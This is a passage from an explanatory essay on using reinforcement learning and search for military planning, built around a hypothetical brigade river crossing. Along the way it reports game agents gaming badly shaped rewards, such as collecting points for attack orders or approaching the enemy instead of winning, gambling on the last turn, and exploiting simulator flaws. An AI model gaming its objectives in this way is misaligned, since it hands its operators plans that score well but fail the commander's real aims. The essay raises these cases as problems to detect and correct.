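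Skills learned in simulation transfer well to real flight for reasons that don't apply to a campaign. The same physical laws govern every flight, and engineers have measured how an F-16 responds to its controls. An agent corrects its course many times a second, so it can quickly offset small errors in the model. If an error is larger, the team can land, change the software and repeat the manoeuvre the next day. A brigade that has put half its companies across a river can't take them back because the ferry was slower than the model predicted, and the army can't fight the same crossing 21 times. The outcome of the crossing also depends on the decisions of Red's soldiers and commanders, which follow no equivalent of the laws of flight.

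Even the X-62A tests used simulated weapons in the first flights and simulated missiles in Have Remy. They therefore give strong evidence about how the agents fly, but much weaker evidence about whether their shots would have hit or their evasions would have worked. When DARPA (2026) announced the first such flights on a standard F-16, it acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about combat AI in the fog and friction of modern war, especially beyond visual range.

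### Varying the parameters

Have Remy varied the simulator's parameters, moved agents between simulators, and had experienced aircrew watch what the agents did. A planning staff could use the same checks before acting on a winning plan.

In the river example, the first check is to rerun the best plans with different values for whatever the staff is unsure of. Suppose plan A attacks all ten Red companies together. Under the square law, it works only if a Red company is worth less than 1.44 Blue companies. Plan B first attacks five Red companies too far from the others to get help, then turns on the rest. It works at any ratio below $144/(25+25)$, or 2.88. If the staff believe the true ratio lies between 1.2 and 1.7, only plan B wins throughout that range. Varying the ratio from game to game during training also discourages an agent from relying on one exact value.

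In its 2019 report, GAO recommended something similar for the Pentagon's own studies, with the Pentagon identifying the key assumptions that the services must vary. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the assumptions and the ranges. If the true ratio is 3, plan B fails as well. Twenty uncertain values with three settings each make about 3.5 billion combinations, so the staff can run only a sample and may miss one in which the plan fails. Worse, they can't vary what the model leaves out. Plan B looks safe because the simulated Red companies stay apart while Blue destroys half of them, and no change to $r$ or $b$ will make the other half come to help.

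### Trying a second simulator

A plan that relies on a flaw in one simulator should do worse in another that lacks the flaw. In the example of the 1,000 plans, the plan that scored 76 per cent in the first simulator would score about 50 per cent in a second one with independent errors of the same size, and the staff would know something was wrong.

But simulators are seldom independent. Designers draw on the same weapons data, doctrine and often equations. If the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the second will score the plan at about 69 per cent and seem to confirm it. Davis and Blumenthal give a reason to expect correlated errors, since an organisation that accepts a new model because it matches the old one selects for errors the two share. When two simulators disagree, the staff still have to find out which is wrong. In 1989, analysts' estimates of the minimum force that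 NATO needed to defend its front ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and those presenting them did not at first acknowledge the contradiction.

The check also weakens with use. If the staff run the best 100 plans through the second simulator and keep the one that scores highest, they are now selecting for that simulator's errors too. If the errors are independent, the winner will appear to succeed about 70 per cent of the time in the second simulator, even though every plan's true success rate is still 50 per cent. It is safer to choose the plan first and then test it once in the second simulator.

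### Reviewing surprising wins

The third check is to have experienced officers replay any win that looks too good and work out what it depended on. If a crossing succeeds because companies on ferries take hardly any losses, an engineer officer will probably notice. The staff can then raise those losses to a believable level and run the plan again. If the advantage disappears, they have found an exploit and can correct the rule before training continues.

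Reviewers can dismiss good plans and miss exploits. EURISKO's opponents were experienced players, and they laughed at the fleet that beat them. In Have Remy, fighter pilots saw evasions that they didn't recognise from their training, and such manoeuvres may be errors or discoveries. Experts may also have learned some of their beliefs from flawed models, like the officers who thought certain regions impenetrable. Exploits can also look ordinary. A plan that crosses at the obvious site and time, and gains 10 points because the model slightly underestimates ferry losses, will attract no attention. Trials with human planners may expose some of these cases, though planners who use the same combat model will get the same ferry losses.

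Reviewing only the winners also misses good plans that the simulator scored too low. If the model undervalues surprise, a small, fast attack on Red's flank may rank 600th out of 1,000, and no officer will see the replay. To find it, the staff would also have to review some lower-ranked plans, starting with those an experienced commander would have expected to work.

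## Setting objectives and rewards

Even an error-free combat model would only predict the result of each plan, and someone would still have to decide which result is best. In Go, the rules settle this, both players accept the result, and the aim never changes. The brigade commander at the river has to take the bridge, keep the brigade fit for the next battle and spare the town on the far bank, perhaps before peace talks open on day four. Crossing faster means losing more vehicles, and heavier artillery fire saves vehicles but endangers the town.

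Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, describes the goals of real wars as "ambiguous, contested, and evolving". Factions in a government disagree about war aims, and armed forces tend to fall back on measuring their own performance. Lindsay accepts that a designer might model combat as a game in which a side wins by destroying more of the enemy while preserving its own forces. But wars are fought over political disputes, and such a score can't show whether capturing a bridge, for example, would help settle the dispute.

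### Sparse rewards and reward shaping

The simplest reward for the crossing is 1 point if Blue holds the bridge at hour 72 and 0 otherwise. This reward is called sparse because the agent gets no feedback until the end. Goodman and colleagues explain that agents such as AlphaZero coped with sparse rewards because patterns on the board predict the winner. But an agent has to succeed sometimes before it can learn what leads to success. Many agents explore by trying a random action now and then, one decision at a time. If a crossing takes six attacking orders in a row, and an untrained agent picks one only a tenth of the time, it will complete about one crossing in a million games.

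Reward shaping gives an agent smaller rewards on the way to its main goal. Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, found that it significantly improved performance and shortened training time in a simulated capture-the-flag game at sea. It also let them add a secondary aim, such as saving energy.

Shaping can also teach an agent the wrong behavior. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a training environment for MicroRTS, gives an agent 10 points for winning, 4 for each combat unit it produces and 1 for each valid attack order, so three new combat units are worth more than a win. Making a win worth far more would address this, but the designers avoided it because very large rewards seemed, anecdotally, to make learning worse. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026)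 has the same problem. A win earns 10 points and each attack order against an enemy-occupied tile earns 0.6, even if it does no damage, so 17 such orders are worth more than a win.

There is a safer form of shaping. The designer gives every situation $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as 5 points for each company on the far bank, and rewards the agent only for changes in that value:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

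Over a game of $T$ steps, with the usual discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the extra points add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end of the game, this total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ however the agent played, so the extra points don't change which policy is best. Under this scheme, the US Army's squad-level agent, which may have collected points for approaching the enemy instead of fighting, would have gained nothing overall from doing so. This form of shaping speeds up learning but can't correct a final score that rewards the wrong thing.

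### Victory points at the river

Wargames such as *Flashpoint Campaigns* combine several aims into one score by giving victory points for each feature of the outcome. Goodman and colleagues warn that badly balanced points can lead to implausible behaviour, and that points can discourage an agent from exploring strategies the designer didn't have in mind. For example, if an agent gets points only for taking a bridge, it gets none for crossing at an undefended ford upstream.

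Designers sometimes use rewards to steer an agent's behavior. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) lists the rewards for *TigerClaw*, a StarCraft II scenario in which Blue crosses a dry river bed. A Blue unit earns 10 points for crossing and loses 10 for going back, so it can't collect more by moving back and forth. Blue also gains 10 points for each Red unit it destroys and loses 10 for each Blue unit Red destroys. Blue gets no points for capturing the places beyond the river bed, although capturing them is the purpose of the attack. A second scenario leaves out the points for crossing to encourage Blue to defend.

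For the river crossing, suppose that the staff award 100 points for holding the bridge at hour 72 and 3 for each Red vehicle destroyed, and deduct 2 for each Blue vehicle lost:

| Plan | Bridge | Red vehicles destroyed | Blue vehicles lost | Score with bridge at 100 | Score with bridge at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful crossing | Taken | 0 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
| Stay on the near bank | Not taken | 25 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
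| Reckless last-hour assault | Taken | 0 | 45 | 10 | 60 |

With the bridge at 100, the agent does best by staying on the near bank and shooting. *TABX* (2026) reports similar caution in a simulator of small team battles, where a penalty for losing often makes agents avoid combat. The simulator's designers therefore added a rule that the agents' team loses if time runs out with both sides equally healthy.

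Raising the reward for the bridge to 150 makes the careful crossing the best of the three plans. But the reckless assault now also scores higher than staying put, 60 to 55. If Blue has not crossed by hour 66, when it gives its last orders, the agent will choose the assault.

The agent can also combine the two. Blue could fight from the near bank for most of the three days and then assault the bridge in the last hour, destroying 25 vehicles and losing 55 in all. That scores 115, more than the careful crossing. If Blue would lose 45 vehicles whether or not the assault succeeds, the agent gives up 90 points for a chance at 150, so the assault raises its expected score whenever the chance of success is above 60 per cent.

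This is the last-turn gamble again, because the score counts the lost vehicles but not the effect of lacking them when Red counter-attacks at hour 73. *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a remedy from a combat simulation, a 25-point end-of-game bonus that discouraged units from moving into the enemy's attack range on the last turn. Such a bonus works only if it depends on the force's condition at the end of the game, since an agent that receives it regardless has no reason to hold back. The staff could also continue the simulation to hour 96 and award the points for the bridge only if Blue still holds it. The agent might then gamble at hour 95, unless the game ends at a time it can't predict.

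### Setting the weights by hand

Suppose the commander ranks the careful crossing first, staying put second, the delayed assault third and the reckless assault last. Changing the value of the bridge can't put the careful crossing ahead of the delayed assault, because both plans take the bridge. The staff have to raise the penalty for a lost Blue vehicle above 3 points. With the penalty at 4 and the bridge at 170, the plans score 50, 35, 25 and −10, which matches the commander's ranking.

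Those weights may fail when the situation changes. If Red sends more vehicles to the river, so that Blue can destroy 35 instead of 25 from the near bank, staying put scores 65 and the agent again won't cross.

Goodman and colleagues still recommend trying hand-set rewards first where designers know the game well. The people who designed OpenAI Five's rewards were familiar with Dota 2, which many people had played and which had a clear final aim. The staff at the river have neither that familiarity nor a clear final aim.

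### Offering a choice of trade-offs

The staff can instead keep the aims separate and let the commander choose among the results. Each policy $\pi$ then has a list of expected returns, one for each aim, as *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) sets out:

$$\mathbf{J}(\pi) = (J_1(\pi), \dots, J_m(\pi))$$

The program keeps only the Pareto front, as in the earlier search for varied crossing plans. It drops the reckless assault without needing weights, because the careful crossing takes the same bridge and loses 15 fewer vehicles. It keeps the delayed assault because that plan destroys 25 Red vehicles, but a commander who sees its 55 losses can reject it.

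A Pareto front can offer far too many choices. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the front can be extremely large in complex scenarios. If each aim after the first multiplies the number of plans by about ten, two aims need about ten plans and six need about 100,000. Solving for one set of weights at a time gives a shorter list, but *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) points out that a well-known method of this kind finds only the front's corner points, and the commander may want a compromise between them.

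### Hard limits for law and doctrine

Some aims should not be open to trade at all. If shelling a hospital costs 500 points, an agent will do it whenever it gains more than 500 points elsewhere. A hard constraint removes that option. *C-MORL* (2024) describes a family of methods that maximise one aim while holding the others to set limits:

$$\max_\pi J_1(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \ge c_i \text{ for } i = 2, \dots, m$$

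This can also find compromises that weights miss. In the earlier comparison of four crossing plans, one such compromise is plan C, the fastest plan that loses no more than four companies.

The wording of a limit matters because a limit on average losses can allow a plan that risks disaster. For example, a plan with an 80% chance of losing 10 vehicles and a 20% chance of losing 100 loses 28 on average, which satisfies an average limit of 30. If the limits are too strict, there may be no plan that meets them all, and someone then has to decide which one to relax.

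Some legal rules are easier for software to apply than others. A program can block every order to fire on a marked hospital. But the law of armed conflict also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. To apply that rule, someone has to weigh the value of destroying a bridge, for example, against the danger to a nearby town, and hard limits were meant to avoid such judgments. Applying the rule also requires a simulator that includes civilians.

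### Learning aims from choices and behaviour

A commander may find it easier to choose between two plans than to put a number on a bridge. Preference learning makes use of this. In a method that Goodman and colleagues describe, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent at work and pick the one they prefer. A program fits a reward model $R$ to their choices, and the agent then trains on that model. A common version assumes that the chance of someone preferring clip $A$ to clip $B$ is

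$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If a commander prefers $A$ nine times out of ten, the model puts its reward about 2.2 points above that of $B$.

In the river crossing, a few choices reveal a lot about the weights. Keep each Red vehicle at 3 points, and let $w$ be the value of the bridge and $l$ the penalty for a lost Blue vehicle. A commander who prefers the careful crossing to the delayed assault must have $l > 3$. Ranking staying put between those two plans then gives

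$$75 + 20l < w < 45l$$

With $l$ at 4, the bridge must be worth between 155 and 180 points.

Training a reward model on a commander's choices between pairs of replay clips works well when the commander's aims are already listed. If no clip shows a particular town, the choices give the program no information about the town's value. Short clips can also mislead, since the first hours of a successful crossing may show only burning ferries. Longer replays take more time to judge, and at ten minutes a pair, 500 comparisons would take an officer about 83 hours. Training will also favor plans that the reward model overrates, just as it favors plans that exploit errors in the combat model.

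Inverse reinforcement learning infers human players' aims by looking for a reward that would explain their recorded play, then trains an agent on that reward. Researchers have used this to build a human-like player for *Super Mario*. Goodman and colleagues consider the approach less fragile than copying human moves, but it needs more computing.

A program that infers a commander's goals from past decisions can get them wrong, because different reasons can lead to the same behaviour. A commander who halted at a river may have wanted to save lives, run short of fuel or obeyed an order. If the program takes the halt as a sign of caution, an agent trained on the inferred goals may refuse to cross even when it has plenty of fuel. The program may also treat the commander's mistakes as intentional. Asking the commander to compare a few plans would help to tell these explanations apart.

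### When the orders change

At hour 30, the division tells the brigade to stop crossing, hold Red at the river and send four companies south. Goodman and colleagues use a similar example, in which a player trying to take a strategic location receives orders to fall back and reinforce elsewhere.

An agent trained to take the bridge will tend to keep sending companies across after the objective changes. Its policy encodes which orders worked for the old objective, and the network has no separate entry for "the bridge" that staff could delete. As with a changed scenario, the agent needs retraining. It may have little experience of what the new task most requires, because a policy that has learned to attack rarely practises an orderly withdrawal.

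Search works better here too, because the forward model keeps the rules of movement and combat separate from the score. When the orders change, the staff can redefine success, copy the state of the crossing at hour 30 and search again from there. With the 64 scripted choices and 100 machines assumed earlier, that would take a little over six hours, so the staff would have to cut some runs to finish before the next orders are due. The advantage shrinks if the search relies on a network to evaluate positions, as AlphaZero's does, because that network was trained on the old objective.

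Designers can prepare a policy for some changes in objective. Goodman and colleagues suggest varying the objective during training, or keeping a library of policies for different trade-offs and choosing one when the orders arrive. Command-conditioned reinforcement learning goes further by giving the policy the current command as an input, so one network can follow several commands. These methods help with the kinds of orders designers anticipated, but a library of policies for different trade-offs between losses and speed has none suited to an order such as "hold the bridge but let refugees across".

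### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue that better AI makes people more important in war. They draw on economics: when bread becomes cheaper, people buy more butter, because the two go together. Similarly, when machine learning makes prediction easier, the other things a decision needs become more valuable, namely good data and clear judgment about what matters.

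Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) defines judgment as specifying the payoffs. For a commander, that means setting objectives and the limits on how to pursue them. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over where people can specify these in advance and data are plentiful, as in much of logistics. They think people and machines should share planning, while strategy and command should be left mainly to people. Brenner similarly concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2025) that AI will improve strategic planning but can't be relied on for judgment.

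The argument depends on treating prediction and judgment as separate. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) developed the economic model behind it in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, where they assume that working out payoffs is "not a prediction problem". They saw no way at the time for AI to infer what people value, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments. Preference learning weakens that assumption. After the commander has compared enough plans, a program can predict which of two new crossing plans the commander would choose, and so make some judgments that would otherwise take the commander's time.

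A system that learns from a commander's past choices can't infer a preference that the commander hasn't formed. Agrawal and colleagues treat judgment as the effort of thinking through each situation that might arise. If Red offers a local ceasefire at hour 40, the commander may have no view until the staff have discussed it, and past choices between crossing plans are a poor guide to what that view will be.

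Nor can learning settle whose preferences count. Suppose a commander, an ally and a minister rank three plans:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Careful crossing | Stay put | Delayed assault |
| Ally | Stay put | Delayed assault | Careful crossing |
| Minister | Delayed assault | Careful crossing | Stay put |

Two of the three people prefer the careful crossing to staying put, two prefer staying put to the delayed assault, and two prefer the delayed assault to the careful crossing. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, because each plan would have to score higher than the next, and the last higher than the first. More comparisons from the same people would not help. Somebody has to decide whose view prevails, which in most wars depends on rank, alliance or law.

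Goldfarb and Lindsay's case is therefore strongest for the aims of a war and weaker for a brigade's crossing, where one commander has authority and many choices resemble earlier ones. Even there, prediction can help the commander make judgments as well as add to the need for them. A commander who approved 150 points for the bridge may not realise how much the brigade's condition at hour 73 matters until the agent recommends the delayed assault.

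## Planning with hidden information and against deception

A commander with settled aims still has to plan without knowing where all the enemy's units are. The staff at the river compared their options by copying the simulated crossing at hour 30 and running it forward. Each copy must include a position for every company on both sides, but Blue has seen only some of Red's companies.

### Belief states

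In place of the missing position, Blue can keep a list of possible positions with a probability for each. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, call this the belief state and define it as the probability of each state given everything the agent has done and observed so far. After Blue gives orders $a$ and receives a report $o$, Bayes' theorem turns the old belief $B$ into a new one:

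$$B'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\,B(s)$$

The sum moves every possible arrangement forward by one round. The factor in front then gives more weight to arrangements that would probably have produced the report. The $\propto$ means Blue rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The rule is simple, but the list is enormous. If Red's 10 companies look alike and no two share a hex, they can stand on the 400 hexes in

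$$\binom{400}{10} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{19}$$

ways. A computer that checked a billion arrangements a second would need about 800 years to go through them once. Scouting helps, but not enough. When Blue has found three of the companies and confirmed that 100 other hexes are empty, the remaining seven can still stand in about $3.8 \times 10^{13}$ ways. Checking those would take more than ten hours, and Blue gives orders every six.

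### Sampling possible worlds

The usual shortcut is to guess the hidden information. The program draws one complete arrangement that fits the reports, works out how well each order would do if everyone could see the whole map, and repeats this for many arrangements. It then picks the order with the best average result. Bridge programs have long played this way. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) names one of them as the computer world champion of the time.

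The method has two known flaws. The first, strategy fusion, arises because the program can act differently in situations that a real player could not tell apart. Suppose Red's main force is equally likely to be at either of two crossing sites. If Blue crosses at the unguarded site, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time now and 85 per cent after a round's delay. At the guarded site, it succeeds 20 per cent of the time now and 15 per cent after the delay. Blue could also spend the round scouting, which always finds the main force, but it would lose some vehicles and its chance at the unguarded site would fall to 80 per cent.

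| Blue's order | Score from sampling | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Cross now at one site | 55% | 55% |
| Wait a round, then cross | 85% | 50% |
| Scout for a round, then cross | 80% | 80% |

In every sampled arrangement the program can see where Red is, so after waiting it always crosses at the right site, and scouting looks like a waste of vehicles. It therefore recommends waiting, the worst of the three orders, and may well do so again at hour 6. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, points out that such a program will never find a move whose value lies in gathering information. This is a serious fault in a military planner because reconnaissance is such a move.

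The program can also wrongly assume that the enemy knows hidden information. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player may leave and lose 0.6 points. Playing is worth 0 on average. But in each sample the opponent can see the first player's choice and beats it, so playing appears to lose a full point and the program leaves. The paper's remedy is to look several moves ahead before treating the hidden information as visible. Looking further ahead never makes strategy fusion worse, and looking to the end of a finite game removes it, but each extra move requires many more samples.

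The other flaw, non-locality, arises because a position's value depends on how the enemy would have steered play towards it. Cazenave and Ventos illustrate this with a small game tree, adapted here to the river example. Red has one of three equally likely deployments and replies to Blue's first order by either shelling the ferry or holding fire. If Red shells, Blue can win only against deployment 1. If Red holds fire, Blue can choose plan X, which wins only against deployment 1, or plan Y, which wins against deployments 2 and 3.

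Plan X is the better choice for Blue, even though plan Y looks twice as good when judged by itself. Red knows its own deployment and, in this example, can foresee Blue's choice. It shells the ferry with deployment 2 or 3 and holds fire with deployment 1, so Blue never wins with plan Y but wins with plan X whenever Red has deployment 1. Red's reply is evidence about its deployment, and a program that scores each position separately ignores that evidence.

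Cazenave and Ventos avoid this by recording which deployments each plan beats and keeping the whole Pareto front of plans. But their method assumes that the opponents see everything, so a Blue agent built on it would have nothing to hide and no reason to bluff.

### Information-set search and particle filters

Information-set tree search groups situations that look identical to the player into an information set. The program still guesses a new arrangement for each simulated game, as *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) explains, but it keeps one set of averages for all the arrangements in an information set. At the river there would be a single entry for "hour 6, nothing seen in the north", and so a single order. Waiting would no longer look better than scouting, because the program couldn't choose a different site for each hidden arrangement.

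This fixes strategy fusion for the searching player but not for the others. Goodman, later lead author on the Dstl survey, found the problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The search simulated partners who acted as if they knew their own cards, so hints appeared worthless. Goodman's program reshuffled the hidden cards from each player's point of view at every simulated turn, and won a 2018 competition. A Blue planner with the same fault would simulate a Red that sees through every feint, and would rate feints as useless.

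A particle filter keeps the guesses about the hidden arrangement up to date as reports arrive. In Silver and Veness's method, the program starts with a fixed number of guesses, called particles. After each real order, it picks a particle at random, runs the simulator forward one step, and compares the simulated report with the real one. If they match, it keeps the new arrangement. It repeats this until it has a full set again. Arrangements that fit the reports well are kept more often, so nobody has to write down any probabilities. Combined with tree search, the method performed well at Battleship with about $10^{18}$ states.

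A specific report can rule out every particle. If a drone finds Red companies on three particular hexes, only about one random arrangement in 88,000 fits, so there is roughly a 90 per cent chance that none of 10,000 random particles does. Silver and Veness suggest making new particles by slightly altering old ones, for example by shifting a company to the next hex. But their simulators could run hundreds of thousands of games a second, while the staff's simulator takes 50 seconds for one six-hour round. Moving 10,000 particles forward one round would take 100 machines nearly an hour and a half, even if every particle matched the report.

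### Mixed strategies and regret

A belief about where Red is doesn't settle what Blue should do, because Red is also guessing about Blue. Suppose that each side chooses a site in secret and that Blue's chances are as follows:

| | Red guards north | Red guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Blue crosses north | 20% | 80% |
| Blue crosses south | 60% | 20% |

If Blue always goes north, where its best possible result is, Red will guard the north and cut Blue's chance of success to 20 per cent. Blue does better by choosing at random, with a 40 per cent chance of going north, because it then succeeds 44 per cent of the time whichever site Red guards. Red does best to guard the north 60 per cent of the time. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

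Regret minimisation finds such mixtures by repeated play. If Blue crosses north and meets Red there, it scores 20 but would have scored 60 in the south, so the program adds 40 points of regret to "south". In later games, it chooses each site with probability proportional to that site's accumulated positive regret. When both sides learn this way, their average play approaches the equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation applies the rule separately at every information set, and the superhuman poker programs of the late 2010s used it.

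The method requires a table with an entry for every information set. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) puts the largest games solved this way at about $10^{14}$ information sets. Poker suits the method because a player in Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands.

Replanning during a game can also leave a player open to exploitation if it treats the enemy's earlier choices as fixed. If Blue assumes that Red will guard the north 60 per cent of the time, its chance of success is 44 per cent at either site, so always going south looks as good as any other plan. But if Red noticed, it would move its guards and cut Blue's chance to 20 per cent. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) make this argument with a coin-matching game in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*. The standard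 protection is to let the simulated enemy reconsider its earlier choices. Their agent does this while continuing to train during play, without explicitly building the whole problem. It won over 80 per cent of its Battleship games against an opponent that did no extra reasoning.

### Stratego and Fog of War chess

A neural network can also learn to act directly on observations, with no explicit belief state. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did this, as did DeepMind's DeepNash in 2022 in Stratego, a board wargame in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. DeepNash's network took as input its own pieces, what each enemy piece could still be, and the last 40 moves. Its training method steered self-play towards an equilibrium and away from the rock-paper-scissors cycles that occur in ordinary self-play. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players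 and reached third place on the Gravon games site.

DeepNash also learned to bluff, without being programmed to, because bluffing helped it win games. In one game it chased a strong enemy piece with a weak Scout, as if the Scout were its highest-ranking piece. The human player tried to ambush the Scout with a Spy, the only piece that can beat the highest-ranking piece by attacking it, and lost the Spy.

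*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes modelling the opponent's hidden pieces early in a game as "ineffective, if not impossible", and DeepMind's researchers didn't try it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent called Ataraxos that does this successfully, using a second network trained on the agent's own games to predict the hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos draws likely arrangements from this network, plays each candidate move forward 40 turns, and shifts its policy towards the moves that did best, all in a little over a second.

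Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the agent would not adapt. At the 2025 world championship, attendees played 40 games against it and won two. Training took 16 graphics processors for a week, plus four more for four days, and cost a few thousand dollars in total. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the computing cost was about one five-hundredth of DeepNash's.

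*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) reports that Obscuro, a search program that uses very little learning, beat the top-ranked human at Fog of War chess 16–4 and won 97 of 100 games against other players. It ran on ordinary consumer hardware. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Obscuro keeps a complete list of the positions consistent with its observations, usually up to a million, and samples a few hundred of them each turn. It builds a small game around those positions, solves it for an approximate equilibrium, extends the promising lines and solves it again until time runs out.

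Before solving anything, earlier methods had to list every position that either player might consider possible, or might believe the other considered possible, and so on. In Fog of War chess, that list can reach $10^{18}$ positions, too many for them to handle. Obscuro shortens the list by dropping a position once it can infer that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out. This approach has no theoretical guarantee, but it works well in practice and still allows bluffing.

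Hidden information alone no longer prevents AI from playing games well, as the Generals.io agent's results also show. The number of possibilities doesn't explain why so little game-playing AI has reached military planning either. A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways, far more than the $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ arrangements of Red's companies.

Blue lacks the position evaluator and the fast simulation that these agents relied on. Obscuro evaluates positions with Stockfish, a chess program that developers have refined for years, and no such evaluator exists for brigade operations. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish with a crude count of pieces and visible squares, the full version scored 82 per cent against the weakened one. Ataraxos needed 163 million training games. If each simulated crossing takes ten minutes, 100 of the staff's machines would need 31 years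 to run that many.

### When the enemy sets the error rate

Hiding deprives Blue of information, while deception supplies false information. Blue gives a 30 per cent chance to Red making its main effort in the north. A drone then reports massed armour there. If the main effort really is in the north, the drone reports it 90 per cent of the time, and if it isn't, the drone gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a northern main effort is now

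$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 66\%$$

Now suppose that Red has set out decoy tanks in the north, which raise the false-alarm rate to 80 per cent. The same report gives

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.83} \approx 33\%$$

Blue has learned almost nothing from the sighting. If Blue doesn't know about the decoys, it will keep using the old error rate and be twice as confident as it should be.

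Collecting more reports can make this worse. With the 20 per cent rate, three independent sightings would push Blue's estimate above 97 per cent. With the 80 per cent rate, they justify only 38 per cent, and if the same decoys fool all three drones, the second and third reports add nothing. Trials before the war can measure how often a drone mistakes farm vehicles for tanks, but not how often it will mistake decoys that Red hasn't built yet.

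Red therefore influences the false-alarm rate through its use of decoys. If Red uses decoys only half the time when its main effort is elsewhere, the false-alarm rate averages 50 per cent, and a sighting means a 44 per cent chance that the main effort is there. Blue can try to estimate Red's habits, or it can look for a plan that holds up whatever they are, as the 40–60 mixture did at the two sites. The Stratego agents handle bluffs in roughly the second way. Ataraxos evaluates moves as if its opponent played the way it does, and Niemeijer, who could bluff in any way the rules allow, won only once against it.

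That protection covers only deceptions the game allows. A Stratego player can misrepresent a piece only through its position and movement, and the piece's first battle reveals its true rank. In a real operation, Red can fake radio traffic, leave false orders for Blue to find or build a dummy bridge. If the designer left decoys out of the simulator, the agent has learned from millions of crossings that what looks like massed armour in the north is always real, and more training will only reinforce that belief.

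### Possibilities missing from the list

Every Stratego player knows that the enemy has one Flag, one Spy and eight Scouts, and what each can do. In war, even a visible unit's capabilities may be unknown. Goodman and colleagues mention that a player may not know the capabilities of enemy units at the start of a scenario.

Existing methods can handle some of this uncertainty. If Red might have from 8 to 14 companies, the number of arrangements rises about a millionfold, to $2.5 \times 10^{25}$, still far fewer than in Stratego. The designer can vary the range of Red's guns in the same way, or give Red several possible aims. Red's aims matter because equilibrium guarantees apply to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If Red only wants to delay Blue until the peace talks, a strategy that is safe when Red is fighting for the bridge may work poorly.

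The methods fail when the true situation is not among the possibilities, or particles, that they track. Under Bayes' theorem, a possibility with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. If no particle includes a Red bridging unit that could counter-attack across the river, new reports will not add one. Sometimes no particle can explain what the drones detect, and all of them are eliminated, which at least warns the staff. A wrong explanation that fits well enough to survive is more dangerous. The staff could reserve 10 per cent of the probability for "something else", but a simulator can't play out a situation that nobody has specified.

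Human staffs also miss possibilities, and enemies have fooled many of them. But an officer may think of a new possibility during an operation, like the flood at hour 18. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators".

### Reports from units to the commander

Blue's commander has incomplete information about Blue's own forces as well as Red's, because the commander depends on what units report. A unit under fire sends a short message, perhaps with a guess at the enemy's strength, rather than everything it can see. None of the games that Goodman and colleagues compared in their 2020 survey has this limit. Computer wargames already had to model delays and limits on orders going down to units. Goodman and colleagues expected future wargames to need the same for reports coming back up, and found relatively little research on the subject.

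At the river, a company that meets Red at hour 9 may not get a message through until hour 14, so Blue may give its hour 12 orders believing the ridge is empty. The belief state then also has to include the possible positions of Blue's own companies. If each of the 12 could be on its expected hex or any of the six around it, the number of arrangements rises to about $3.6 \times 10^{29}$.

A planner must also interpret missing reports, and the enemy can change how often intact units fail to report. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Red has destroyed a company, and that an intact company fails to report 10 per cent of the time. If no report arrives, the chance that the company has been destroyed rises to 53 per cent. If Red jams the radios so that half of the intact companies fail to report, it rises to only 18 per cent.

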